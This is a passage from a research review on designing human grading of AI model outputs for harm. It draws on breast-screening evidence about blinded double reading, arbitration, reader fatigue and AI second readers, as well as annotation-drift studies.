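| Not blinded, with arbitration | 2.3% | 72.7% |

Non-blinded reading without arbitration had the same sensitivity as blinded reading with arbitration, but recalled about a quarter more women. Readers who deferred informally to each other therefore missed as many cancers as when a third reader arbitrated, and removed fewer false alarms. Non-blinded reading with arbitration missed the most cancers, but Cooper and colleagues point out that nobody tested statistically whether it differed from blinded reading with arbitration.

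Influence also seems to depend on who reads first. In the Scottish service that de Vries and colleagues studied, second readers start out blinded but can choose to see the first reader's name and opinion. Pairs tended to agree less the more years of experience the second reader had relative to the first (a correlation of −0.40 with kappa). Experience might affect agreement whatever the order, so comparing the same two people in both orders is more informative. For four of the ten readers with enough data for this, agreement with their partners differed significantly depending on whether they read first or second.

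De Vries and colleagues found no link between a pair's agreement and its recall or cancer detection rates. This is weak reassurance because some of the 81 pairs had read few cases, the analysis left out interval cancers, and the service had no record of which readers had looked at the other reader's opinion. The team suggests that newly qualified readers could learn from seeing a senior colleague's opinion. A lab can give graders the same chance to learn, without biasing their decisions, if it reveals the first grade only after the second grader has submitted a decision.

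### Dominance and conformity in meetings

When panel members meet to settle a dispute, they can no longer be blind to one another. Hackney and colleagues describe two problems that research on groups has identified. One member may dominate, so that opinions don't carry equal weight, and members may shift their judgement towards what they think the others want to hear. In one of the studies under review, Hukkinen and colleagues didn't let readers discuss disputed mammograms, so that no reader could overrule another. How often either problem changes a screening decision is unknown, and the review lists how panels reach decisions as a subject for future research.

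Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, transcribed 106 minutes of discussion among three technologists who met in a hospital to settle disputes over sleep recordings. Most of it concerned the classification guidelines. But jokes about a colleague's grading style or background sometimes distracted the panel, and some decisions favoured the views of the most dominant members or those who seemed most expert. The same thing happened when the three met by video, although by then they had already worked together in person.

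A dominant group member does the most harm when another member has noticed something important that the dominant one missed. In the case of the man who wants to know which evenings his former partner visits her gym, a junior grader may have read the whole conversation while a senior colleague has read only the polite note at the end. If the junior grader defers, the lab records the response as harmless and the discussion as successful.

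### Pooling votes without discussion

A lab can avoid these pressures by collecting more independent votes and counting them. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, tested this on 182 mammograms that 101 American radiologists had read separately. They drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists and applied three rules to each group's votes:

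- Under the majority rule, a woman is recalled if more than half of the group votes for recall.
- Under the quorum rule, the share of votes needed can be higher or lower than half. It should lie between the readers' average false-positive rate and their average sensitivity.
- The weighted quorum rule also gives more weight to accurate readers. A reader who is right in a proportion p of cases gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), so one who is right 90% of the time (weight 2.20) can outvote two who are right 70% of the time (0.85 each).

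Under all three rules, groups of radiologists caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the average radiologist, and they also outperformed the best radiologist in the group. The average radiologist caught 76.2% of cancers and recalled 33.6% of healthy women. With one quorum, five radiologists caught 86.1% of cancers at a similar false-positive rate. With a different quorum, they cut false alarms to 22.6% while catching about as many cancers as one radiologist. The gains levelled off at about nine radiologists.

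The quorum rule can help where majority voting fails. Suppose the graders described earlier, who catch only 40% of refusals that reveal part of a harmful answer, also wrongly flag 5% of harmless refusals. If five such graders err independently, a majority vote catches 32% of the harmful cases, fewer than one grader alone. Requiring only two flags out of five catches 66% and wrongly flags about 2% of harmless refusals. However, the lab has to know roughly how accurate its graders are to choose the threshold, and the gain will be smaller if graders tend to miss the same cases.

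Wolf and colleagues could not compare their rules with discussion because their radiologists never met. They argue that voting is more transparent than discussion and avoids groupthink, which is reasonable but untested in their data. The radiologists were reading a test set, and they recalled far more healthy women than readers do in practice. For comparison, English first readers recall about 4.5% of women in whom screening finds no cancer. For routine use, Wolf and colleagues suggest starting with two readers and collecting more votes only if those two disagree.

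*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, the chest X-ray study, compared voting with discussion, though only on consistency. For fractures, its two panels agreed with each other as well under an either-positive rule (alpha 0.75) as after discussion (0.74). For cloudy areas of lung, where the dispute was usually over what a visible patch represented, the either-positive rule did much worse than a majority vote (0.43 versus 0.62), and discussion (0.61) did no better than the vote. A lab that knows which kinds of dispute discussion helps with could therefore use it only for those.

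### Exchanging written reasons

Structured adjudication is meant to let experts exchange arguments without social pressure. They first grade alone, then take turns reviewing the disputed cases, reading one another's reasons and recording a new decision with their own reasons. Panel members usually don't know who the others are.

After their experience with meetings, Schaekermann and colleagues built a system for discussing disputed grades and recruited 36 sleep experts in 12 panels of three. Each panel classified the 30-second windows of one night's recording into five types, such as wakefulness or dream sleep. For each disputed window, experts had to support their decision with at least one of 36 guideline rules and indicate how far the recording met the rule's conditions. Comments were optional. In an early version, some experts changed their grades without reading the discussion, so the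 final version opened it automatically.

The experts disagreed about 4,543 of 10,349 windows (44%). After three rounds, in which each member reviewed the disputes once, they had settled 2,876 and left 1,667 (37% of the disputes) unresolved. The chest X-ray panels, who exchanged anonymous comments, settled 88% of their disputes within two rounds. Their task was different, so the gap doesn't show that one system works better.

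Neither figure shows that anyone changed their mind for a good reason. Schaekermann and colleagues' system displayed how many panel members had voted for each label. If two experts agree and a third dissents, they can settle the dispute fastest if the dissenter gives in. Pseudonyms remove the influence of rank, but not this pressure to join the majority. The team also had no correct answers to check the settled labels against.

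The chest X-ray study gives some idea of when reasons persuade. In one case, the only radiologist who thought the heart was enlarged convinced the other two by measuring its width against the chest. Radiologists who had missed a broken rib quickly accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. But in another case, two panels each settled a dispute about the same image and one of them got it wrong, since one decided that the patient had a collapsed lung and the other decided that the patient did not.

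Research on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade from photographs of the retina, has the same difficulty measuring accuracy. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade images separately and then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Individually, the specialists had caught 74% to 82% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse, and a majority vote had caught 88%. But the consensus was the specialists' own, so if they had talked one another into a mistake, the study would have counted it as a correct answer. The results therefore don't establish that discussion was right about the remaining 12%.

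Krause and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the consensus was better than the vote. The earliest sign of the disease is a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, which can take up a pixel or less in a low-resolution image, so a program should detect mild disease better when it reads sharper images. When the team scored its program against the consensus, sharper images raised the score from 0.952 to 0.984, where 1 is perfect. Against the majority vote, the gain was only about 0.01. This suggests that the vote had missed some of the small lesions the program now found. However, the team had tuned the program on other images with consensus grades, so it may partly have learned how such panels decide.

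The discussions also exposed gaps in the grading rules. When judging swelling, some specialists had been using a wider zone around the centre of the retina than the protocol specified. Others disagreed about the boundary between moderate and severe disease, which the standard scale does not settle for every image. Many disputes disappeared once the panel agreed on more precise definitions, which a vote on each image would not have produced.

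Experts can get these results without meeting in person. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, compared one panel that met in person with four that worked remotely, each grading the same 499 images. The remote panels continued until they had settled every dispute. Their weighted kappas with the in-person panel ranged from 0.921 to 0.963. These kappas cover all the images, including any that everyone found easy, so agreement on the disputed ones was probably lower. The two remote panels that used a rubric listing specific features needed fewer rounds than the two that graded severity alone.

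Evidence about accuracy has to come from tasks with known answers. Schaekermann and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments with online workers, report that labels were more accurate when workers exchanged written arguments than when their votes were combined statistically, and that live discussion improved accuracy further. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, also found that discussion can increase accuracy. They put workers in groups of three with one dissenter and had them discuss short texts, either to identify a factual relation or to spot sarcasm.

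Several features of that experiment protected workers who disagreed. Workers gave their final answers privately and could call a case "irresolvable" instead of picking a label. Those with few disputes got extra items to classify, so agreeing didn't save work. Whether workers resolved a dispute depended partly on its cause and how much they discussed it. Harm grading involves disputes like those in both the factual task and the sarcasm task. Deciding whether a response reveals a weak type of lock resembles the factual task, while deciding whether a story endorses its bigoted shopkeeper is closer to judging sarcasm, where it is harder to define what makes a label more accurate.

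### What the adjudicator should see

The first two graders need to be blinded to each other's grades because doubtful outputs are identified by their independent disagreement. This reason doesn't apply to the adjudicator, who sees an output only after the graders have disagreed, so hiding the grades from the adjudicator needs a different justification.

Practice varies on whether the person who settles a disagreement sees the earlier scores. Scottish arbitrators see both readers' assessments, but the third reader in the ulcerative colitis trials mentioned earlier does not see the first two scores. In *Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management*, a 2026 test of AI assistants, the primary author settled 61 disputed scores after comparing both sets of ratings and notes, without an outside arbitrator. Neither the Scottish study nor the AI test compared adjudicators who saw the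 earlier scores with adjudicators who didn't on the same disputes.

Knowing that an output is disputed can affect an adjudicator's decision even if the adjudicator doesn't see the individual grades. In the main example, a disputed output has a 15% chance of being harmful, compared with 5% for outputs in general. An adjudicator who assumes that a split between two graders means even odds will flag too many. If the lab mixes in unmarked undisputed outputs, the adjudicator has more to read but can't tell which outputs are disputed, and the lab may also find harmful outputs that both graders passed.

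Graders' reasons are more useful to an adjudicator than their grades alone. A grade adds one more opinion, which the adjudicator may follow out of deference, but the adjudicator can check a reason that cites a sentence in the output or a clause in the rubric. The disputes about the broken ribs and the measured heart involved reasons that could be checked this way. Reasons can also mislead, particularly if one grader writes more confidently than the other. Attaching a name or job title to them would bring back the deference that blinding is meant to prevent.

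An adjudicator could get most of both benefits by recording a decision from the output and the rubric alone, then reading the graders' reasons without their names, and then confirming or changing the decision. The lab would keep both decisions so that it could see how often the reasons changed the outcome and in which direction. This procedure is an inference from the studies above, and none of them tested it.

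The reasons experts write down while resolving a disagreement can later help other graders. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye-care workers graded difficult images and then received feedback. Those who could also read the experts' adjudication discussions understood the reasoning behind the correct diagnosis significantly better than those who saw only which of their labels were wrong.

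## Trial and laboratory evidence on grader fatigue

The calculations so far assume that a grader's error rates are fixed. In practice, someone who has already read 150 responses that day may grade the next one differently from the first because of tiredness, boredom or habit. Laboratory experiments suggest that people miss more as the work goes on, while the largest trial in breast screening suggests that they mainly become less likely to flag anything as suspicious.

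### Vigilance in the laboratory

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance also dropped after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it has shaped working rules ever since. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites regulations that give staff a break every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage security.

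Experiments with medical images have had less consistent results. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six of them. When radiologists and trainees looked for lung nodules in 100 CT scans, their sensitivity fell by 41 percentage points over the session. In sessions of 100 chest X-rays, it fell by 8 points. In sessions of 60 bone X-rays, sensitivity hardly changed but specificity rose by 27 points. Sessions of 50 mammograms showed no significant change, and readers of 27 mammograms improved on both measures.

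The CT result is so large that the experiment's design probably contributed to it. The scans scrolled past at a fixed speed, so readers could not slow down for a difficult one. This made the task more like watching a radar screen than reading a mammogram. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the classic vigilance experiments used fleeting signals, while a screening image stays on view until the reader moves on. Grading is like screening in this respect, because a model's response also stays on the screen.

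People in an experiment also know that nobody will come to harm if they miss something. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, only four of which took place in real working conditions. In one of the four, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. A decrement did appear when bags arrived quickly, which is a reason for a lab to be wary of hourly quotas.

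### The CO-OPS trial

English screening centres arrange mammograms in batches, and both readers normally work through a batch in the same order. If attention fades during a batch, both will be least attentive for the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a simple change in which the second reader starts from the other end of the batch, so that at least one fresh reader sees each woman's images. If this worked, the readers should disagree more often and the programme should find more cancers.

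The CO-OPS trial ran for a year at 46 centres. In total, 360 readers examined mammograms from 1,194,147 women, in 37,688 batches with a median size of 35. Software randomly assigned each batch to one of two equal groups just before a reader opened it. The batch's two readers worked in opposite orders in one group and in the same order, either both forwards or both backwards, in the other. A reader working backwards therefore couldn't tell which group the batch belonged to.

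| | Same order | Opposite order | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 597,505 | 596,642 | |
| Cancer detected | 0.87% | 0.88% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Reversing the order made no detectable difference to any outcome measured. The team designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, and the confidence interval for cancer detection excludes a benefit of that size. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not get the intended reading order, which would reduce any measured effect but would be unlikely to eliminate it.

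A more serious objection is that many second readers could look up the first reader's decision. If they relied on it when tired, their lapses would not show. But at the 16 centres whose software hid that decision from the second reader, the cancer detection rate was again 0.88% when the two readers worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order.

The team then checked whether readers' attention had faded in the first place. In an unplanned analysis, they looked only at first readers and compared cases by their position in the batch. The odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same for the 40th case as for the first (odds ratio 0.987, interval 0.929 to 1.048), but the recall rate, the share of women sent for further tests, fell from 6.4% to 4.6% over the batch.

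Although individual readers drifted this much, reversing the reading order did not affect the disagreement rate. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that this is because readers differ in which features worry them. The extra women one reader recalls at the start of a batch may not be the ones a colleague would recall at the same point, so matching up the two readers' cautious periods adds little agreement.

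### Tired readers or stricter ones

The trial report gives several possible reasons why the expected decrement did not appear. A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, and in laboratory studies performance usually stops falling 25 to 35 minutes into the task, so the sessions may have been too short. The readers were also experienced, and experience seems to protect people who watch closed-circuit television from the decrement. Finally, the decrement may come from people demanding more evidence as time passes rather than losing skill. In that case, readers who begin by recalling women on very slight signs can become stricter without missing many cancers.

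The 2024 follow-up addressed the first of these reasons. Many readers had worked through several batches in a row, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues treated batches less than 20 minutes apart as one session and measured performance over as many as 200 cases, which took most readers more than two hours. They also included the 2,046 cancers found within three years of a clear screen. Sensitivity did not change significantly. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.99% at the 40th case, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. Readers also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55.

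The fall over the first 40 cases is smaller here than in the trial report, partly because the new analysis left out the first case of each session and adjusted for the women's ages and screening history. Differences between women early and late in a batch are unlikely to explain the drift, because it also appeared when readers worked through the batch in reverse order. Readers regained some of their caution after a break of 20 minutes or more, and they were most cautious at the start of a working day.

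The finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a decline in cancer detection. In the follow-up, the estimated odds of detecting a cancer change by a factor of 0.998 for every five extra cases. Over 200 cases that compounds to about 0.92, an 8% fall in the odds, and the data are compatible with anything from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. Readers also chose when to stop and could take a break if they felt tired, so the results don't show how well they would do if required to read 200 cases.

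In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed Norwegian records of 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists. They found that sensitivity and false alarms both fell slightly later in a batch. They counted a cancer as missed only if the other reader had caught it, so their count of missed cancers leaves out those that both readers missed.

Signal detection theory can separate a reader's skill from their strictness in these figures. The measure d′ describes how well the reader tells cancers from healthy breasts, and c describes how much evidence the reader requires before flagging a case.

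d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The last two columns below show the values the formulas give for the Norwegian results.

| Position in batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | Skill (d′) | Strictness (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
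| 60 | 87.7% | 95.2% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 85.9% | 95.9% | 2.82 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 96.8% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Over 300 mammograms, readers' skill barely changes, but their strictness more than doubles. The Norwegian and English results therefore conflict less than they appear to. Readers in both countries became stricter, and any increase in missed cancers was small or undetectable.

Harder material may tire people sooner. In a training study of breast MRI, which requires a reader to review more images per woman than mammography does, *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports that overall accuracy tended to worsen beyond 50 scans in a batch. A forty-message conversation is probably closer to an MRI scan than to a mammogram in how much there is to review, but we can't derive a batch size for conversations from either result.

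### Long working days

In a 2010 experiment by Krupinski and colleagues, 40 radiologists and trainees read 60 bone X-rays, half of them with fractures, once before any clinical work and once after a day of it. According to *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*, accuracy fell by at least 4% after the day's work and the readers' eyes focused less well, and a second experiment with CT scans confirmed the result. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that fracture detection fell more among trainees than among specialists, and that studies of end-of-day reading from the 1970s and 1980s had conflicting results.

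Hospital records also suggest that fatigue increases errors. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of 8,062 images that ten trainees had interpreted on long shifts. Serious discrepancies between the trainee's report and the final one rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. *Errors in Radiology* reports the same team's finding that 29% of all errors on 12-hour overnight shifts fell in the last two hours. If the workload was even, a doubled error rate in those hours would produce about the same share. In 2.9 million examinations, Hanna and colleagues also found that serious discrepancies were more common on longer and busier shifts.

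Such records can't fully separate the effects of fatigue from those of harder cases, since patients who need a scan at five in the morning may be sicker. The pattern isn't universal either. In a *Correction* to their 2023 study of fracture X-rays, Huhtanen and colleagues report no significant increase in errors on evening or night shifts overall, though trainees did make more errors at night. Labs have better evidence for limiting the length of the grading day than for requiring breaks every half hour, especially for less experienced graders.

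### Rare targets

How strictly people judge depends on how often the target appears, as well as on an item's position in a batch. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. Researchers later found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

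Much of this also seems to be a shift of threshold. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people find fewer of them, raise fewer false alarms, and decide more quickly that nothing is there. But they also look at fewer objects before they give up, so some of the misses come from not searching enough. A grader who skims a long agent transcript because the last 80 were harmless could miss a single dangerous command in the same way.

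The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only short periods in which targets were common and searchers received feedback increased detection, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did no better than having two people screen each image. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, possibly because its task was easy.

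If harm grading works similarly, a lab that grades each model in its own session will exaggerate the difference between models. Suppose an old model gives many harmful responses and a new one gives few. After the first fifty refusals, graders will expect little harm from the new model and will miss a larger share of its harmful responses.

### Drift among people who label text

There is little direct evidence on harm graders. The closest study is *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), in which 908 Americans each labeled a batch of 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The 50th tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive language. The mammogram readers drifted in the same direction.

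The statistics are weaker than they look. Fifteen people labelled each batch, and all fifteen saw its tweets in the same order. If milder tweets happened to fall late in some batches, all fifteen people's labels would have reflected that. The standard errors match those from treating all 44,550 labels as independent, although there were only 3,000 tweets. Beck and colleagues accept that a failure of randomisation could explain the slope. They could not tell whether late labels were less accurate or only less severe, or what happens after 50 tweets.

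Agreement can fall much further over weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three increasingly repeated the same label many times in a row, which suggests that they had stopped thinking about each tweet. Working faster was not clearly linked to disagreement.

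Timing had the strongest link to agreement. On the 901 tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, kappa was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the scattered timing of the later work to university deadlines. But students who labelled so many tweets at nearly the same time were quite possibly sitting together, and some of their agreement may have come from conversation. It would be unwise to have graders work this way to raise kappa.

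Average accuracy can also hide a sharp decline in one person's accuracy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined the records of crowdworkers who had each labelled 200 small pictures. The workers' average accuracy was 94.9%, but one worker, chosen as an extreme case, was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then became much less accurate.

Labels can also depend on what the annotator has just read. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found this effect in three datasets, with labels sometimes moving towards the previous label and sometimes away from it. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, she tended to score the next one as less subjective. By analogy, the story about the bigoted shopkeeper may look mild to a grader who has just read ten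 pieces of real propaganda.

Some teams limit session length anyway. For *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a collection of Bangla memes labeled for sarcasm and offensiveness, annotators worked in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes with compulsory breaks and labeled at most about 50 memes a day. The team chose the cap because annotators said they lost focus beyond it. Their reports are a reasonable basis for a working rule, but they are not evidence that the cap improved the labels.

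### The strain of harmful content

Harm graders may spend hours reading threats, abuse and instructions for violence. The best evidence on how this affects people comes from content moderators, who review posts for online platforms. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators, recruited mainly through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On standard questionnaires, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for depression.

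Questionnaires probably overstate the number of clinical cases. In a smaller American sample, 5 of 19 moderators met the PTSD cut-off on a questionnaire, but clinical interviewers found the disorder in only one. The interviewers still rated moderators' symptoms as more severe than those of data labellers and technical support staff.

In the international sample, daily hours spent on distressing material did not significantly predict the severity of PTSD or depression, but distress from intrusive memories of the material did. Limits on exposure may still be sensible, but the survey gives little reason to think they are enough. The survey also could not include people who had already left the job because of the strain.

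Grading a model's outputs has some of the same effects. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), researchers repeatedly asked people who were rating toxic text how the work affected them. In their most negative answers, 30.2% said it harmed their well-being "much more" than similar tasks without toxic language, and another 32.1% said "a bit more". Ganguli and colleagues, by contrast, found that their crowdworkers enjoyed attacking models and reported no significant negative emotions. Those workers had received warnings and could choose topics they were comfortable with, which gave them more control than a grader who has to label whatever comes next.

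Red-teamers may face a further strain because they have to play the attacker. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse et al., 2025) compares this to acting and argues that employers should treat red-teamers' mental health as a workplace safety issue.

It is much less clear whether the strain changes people's labels, and it could push them in either direction. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that people who had witnessed toxic content online had 22% lower odds of rating a new comment as toxic, while people who had been targets of it had 48% higher odds. The first result could reflect desensitisation. But content workers interviewed for *AURA* (2024) described becoming hypervigilant, which might lead them to flag more. Neither study followed the same graders over time to see whether their labels changed.

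In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested software meant to protect moderators by hiding the target of a hateful comment or rewording its most offensive phrases. Eighty people moderated 100 comments, some with the software and some without. Those who saw altered comments were no less tired and felt no better afterwards, although in interviews they said the software had helped. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, but people rated the altered comments as less severe. A lab whose rubric uses a severity scale would therefore change its results by adopting such a tool.

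Letting graders decline certain topics is kinder and probably protects data quality. But if only the most hardened graders accept violent content, the lab will judge violence by a different standard from everything else.

### How a drifting threshold biases a comparison

Suppose a lab compares two equally safe models, A and B. Each produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are harmful. One grader reads them all in ten sessions, each with 100 outputs from model A followed by 100 from model B. The grader's skill stays constant, but their threshold for flagging an output rises during each session. They flag 82% of harmful outputs and 5.8% of harmless ones in the first half of a session, but only 78% and 4.4% in the second half.

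| | Harmful outputs flagged (of 50) | Harmless outputs flagged (of 950) | Reported harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, graded first | 41 | 55 | 9.6% |
| Model B, graded second | 39 | 42 | 8.1% |

Model B appears to be about 16% safer only because its outputs were graded second. The drift is realistic in size, because interpolating between the English recall rates gives a fall of about 14% from the first hundred mammograms in a session to the second. A larger sample would not remove the false difference and would only make it look more certain.

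A second grader who works in the same order drifts in the same way, but adjudication reduces the effect. If a third grader with a steady sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% settles the disputes, and all three err independently, the reported rates are 5.4% for model A and 5.0% for model B. Most of the false difference came from harmless outputs that a single grader had flagged, and the third grader dismisses most of those.

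If the second grader works in the opposite order, each model gets one early reading and one late one, and both come out at 5.2%. Reversing the order had no effect on cancer detection in CO-OPS, but it would help a lab because, unlike a screening programme, a lab has to compare two models on equal terms. Shuffling the two models' outputs together is a simpler way to get the same balance, and it stops graders from learning that one model rarely produces harm. Beck and colleagues also recommend random order.

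Shuffling makes the comparison fair, but it does not make the harm rates themselves correct. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked passages in research papers as "annoying" or not. One of them marked 5.6% of the passages from recent papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. Because the passages came in random order, the shift affected every group of papers alike. Hidden repeats helped to check for drift. The two annotators gave the same label again to 61 and 67 of 80 repeated passages, and few labels changed to or from "annoying".

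A comparison with last year's model has no such protection if the lab reuses last year's grades. To measure how much of an apparent improvement is due to the graders, the lab would have to mix an unlabeled sample of the old model's outputs into the new batch and regrade them.

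## Studies with an AI system as one of the two readers

An LLM judge does not get bored or tired and costs much less than a person, so many evaluations pair one with a human grader and have people review only the cases where the two disagree. Breast screening studies have tested the same arrangement, mainly because radiologists are scarce. The AI systems in these studies were trained on images and make different mistakes from LLM judges, but arbitrators in both settings must decide how far to trust a flag raised only by the AI.

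### Replacing the second reader

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, published in Nature Cancer in March 2026, tested the whole process, including arbitration. The team took past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. They left out 4,398 women, nearly all because Google's AI could not read images with implants or sets of more or fewer than four images. For the other 45,602, they compared the two people who had originally read the mammograms with a pair in which the AI's decision replaced the second person's.

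One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall. The two reader pairs generated 8,732 arbitrations, and 22 accredited readers settled them, working two at a time. They looked first at the current and earlier images and then at the two readers' opinions. The AI's opinion appeared as boxes around suspicious areas, so the arbitrators always knew which flags came from the AI. They knew that no patient's care depended on their decisions.

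The team counted a woman as positive if she had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, a demanding standard because it includes many tumours that nobody had found at the original screen. Sensitivity after arbitration was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. The AI was "non-inferior", meaning that the team could rule out a loss of more than five percentage points. A five-point loss in sensitivity would mean many missed cancers, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.2.

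These averages conceal how much arbitration removed. The published percentages give the following counts.

| When the cancer was found | Cancers | Two people: either flagged | Two people: recalled after arbitration | Person and AI: either flagged | Person and AI: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screens | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
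| At the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

The first row favours the human pair because screening could find those cancers only if the original readers had flagged them. In the other two rows, the person and the AI together flagged 124 cancers that would otherwise have surfaced later, while two people flagged 51. Arbitration reduced these figures to 31 and 21, narrowing the difference from 73 cancers to 10.

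Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Routine screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 appeared between screens, and 52 were found at the next screen. But the arbitrators also correctly overruled 2,307 of the 3,124 false alarms from the AI that they reviewed (74%).

That looks like a good trade-off, but the arbitrators overruled the AI on 80 (76%) of the roughly 105 later cancers it had flagged. For tumours this subtle, they dismissed correct flags about as often as wrong ones.

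Arbitrators sometimes had good grounds for dismissing the AI's flags. Specialists had marked the position of the tumour for 84 of the 93 women. The AI had boxed only the right place in 24 of them, and the right place along with some wrong ones in 20. In four women with several tumours, it found one and missed another. In the remaining 36, it had boxed only healthy tissue, so it had flagged a woman with cancer by accident, and an arbitrator who examined the box would have seen nothing wrong. Three-quarters of the 93 women also had earlier images, which the AI could not use, and arbitrators may have dismissed some flags because the spot had not changed since the last visit.

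An LLM judge can be right by accident in the same way. It might flag the refusal that reveals which car locks are weak, but quote only the harmless sentence that mentions theft. An arbitrator who checks only that sentence will overrule a correct flag. This is another reason for arbitrators to read the whole output first.

### More disputes, fewer readings

At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the AI raised the number of arbitrations from 891 to 2,158. At the other centre, where agreed recalls already went to arbitration, the number rose from 2,558 to 3,125. The AI still removed 46% of the ordinary readings, even counting the cases it could not handle, which two people read. Assuming, as the team did, that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second.

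Disputes can rise because the AI flags more cases than the person it replaces, which a lab can change by adjusting the threshold. They also rise because people and machines make different mistakes. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a study in which AI and radiologists each raised false alarms on 10% of examinations, but only 13% of the false alarms overlapped. When two readers rarely share a false alarm, few of those errors slip through as agreement, and the arbitrator has a chance to remove the rest. But this adds to the arbitrator's work, and a lab that plans for only as many disputes as two people produce will probably run short of time.

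### Adding an AI reader to two people

Some programmes keep both human readers and use the AI as a third. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) followed 15,356 women in the German programme. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's score, and a case went to a consensus meeting if any of the three readers flagged it.

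The AI added 861 cases to the 1,403 that the radiologists had flagged. These contained 10 cancers, which raised the total from 105 to 115, and the number of women recalled rose from 689 to 838. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were all of a slow-growing type. The AI missed 13 cancers that a radiologist had caught, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. Lehnen and colleagues estimate that if the AI had replaced one radiologist instead of joining two, screening would have found about 110 cancers and sent 1,848 cases to the meeting. These figures exclude cancers that all three readers missed, because the study had no follow-up to find them.

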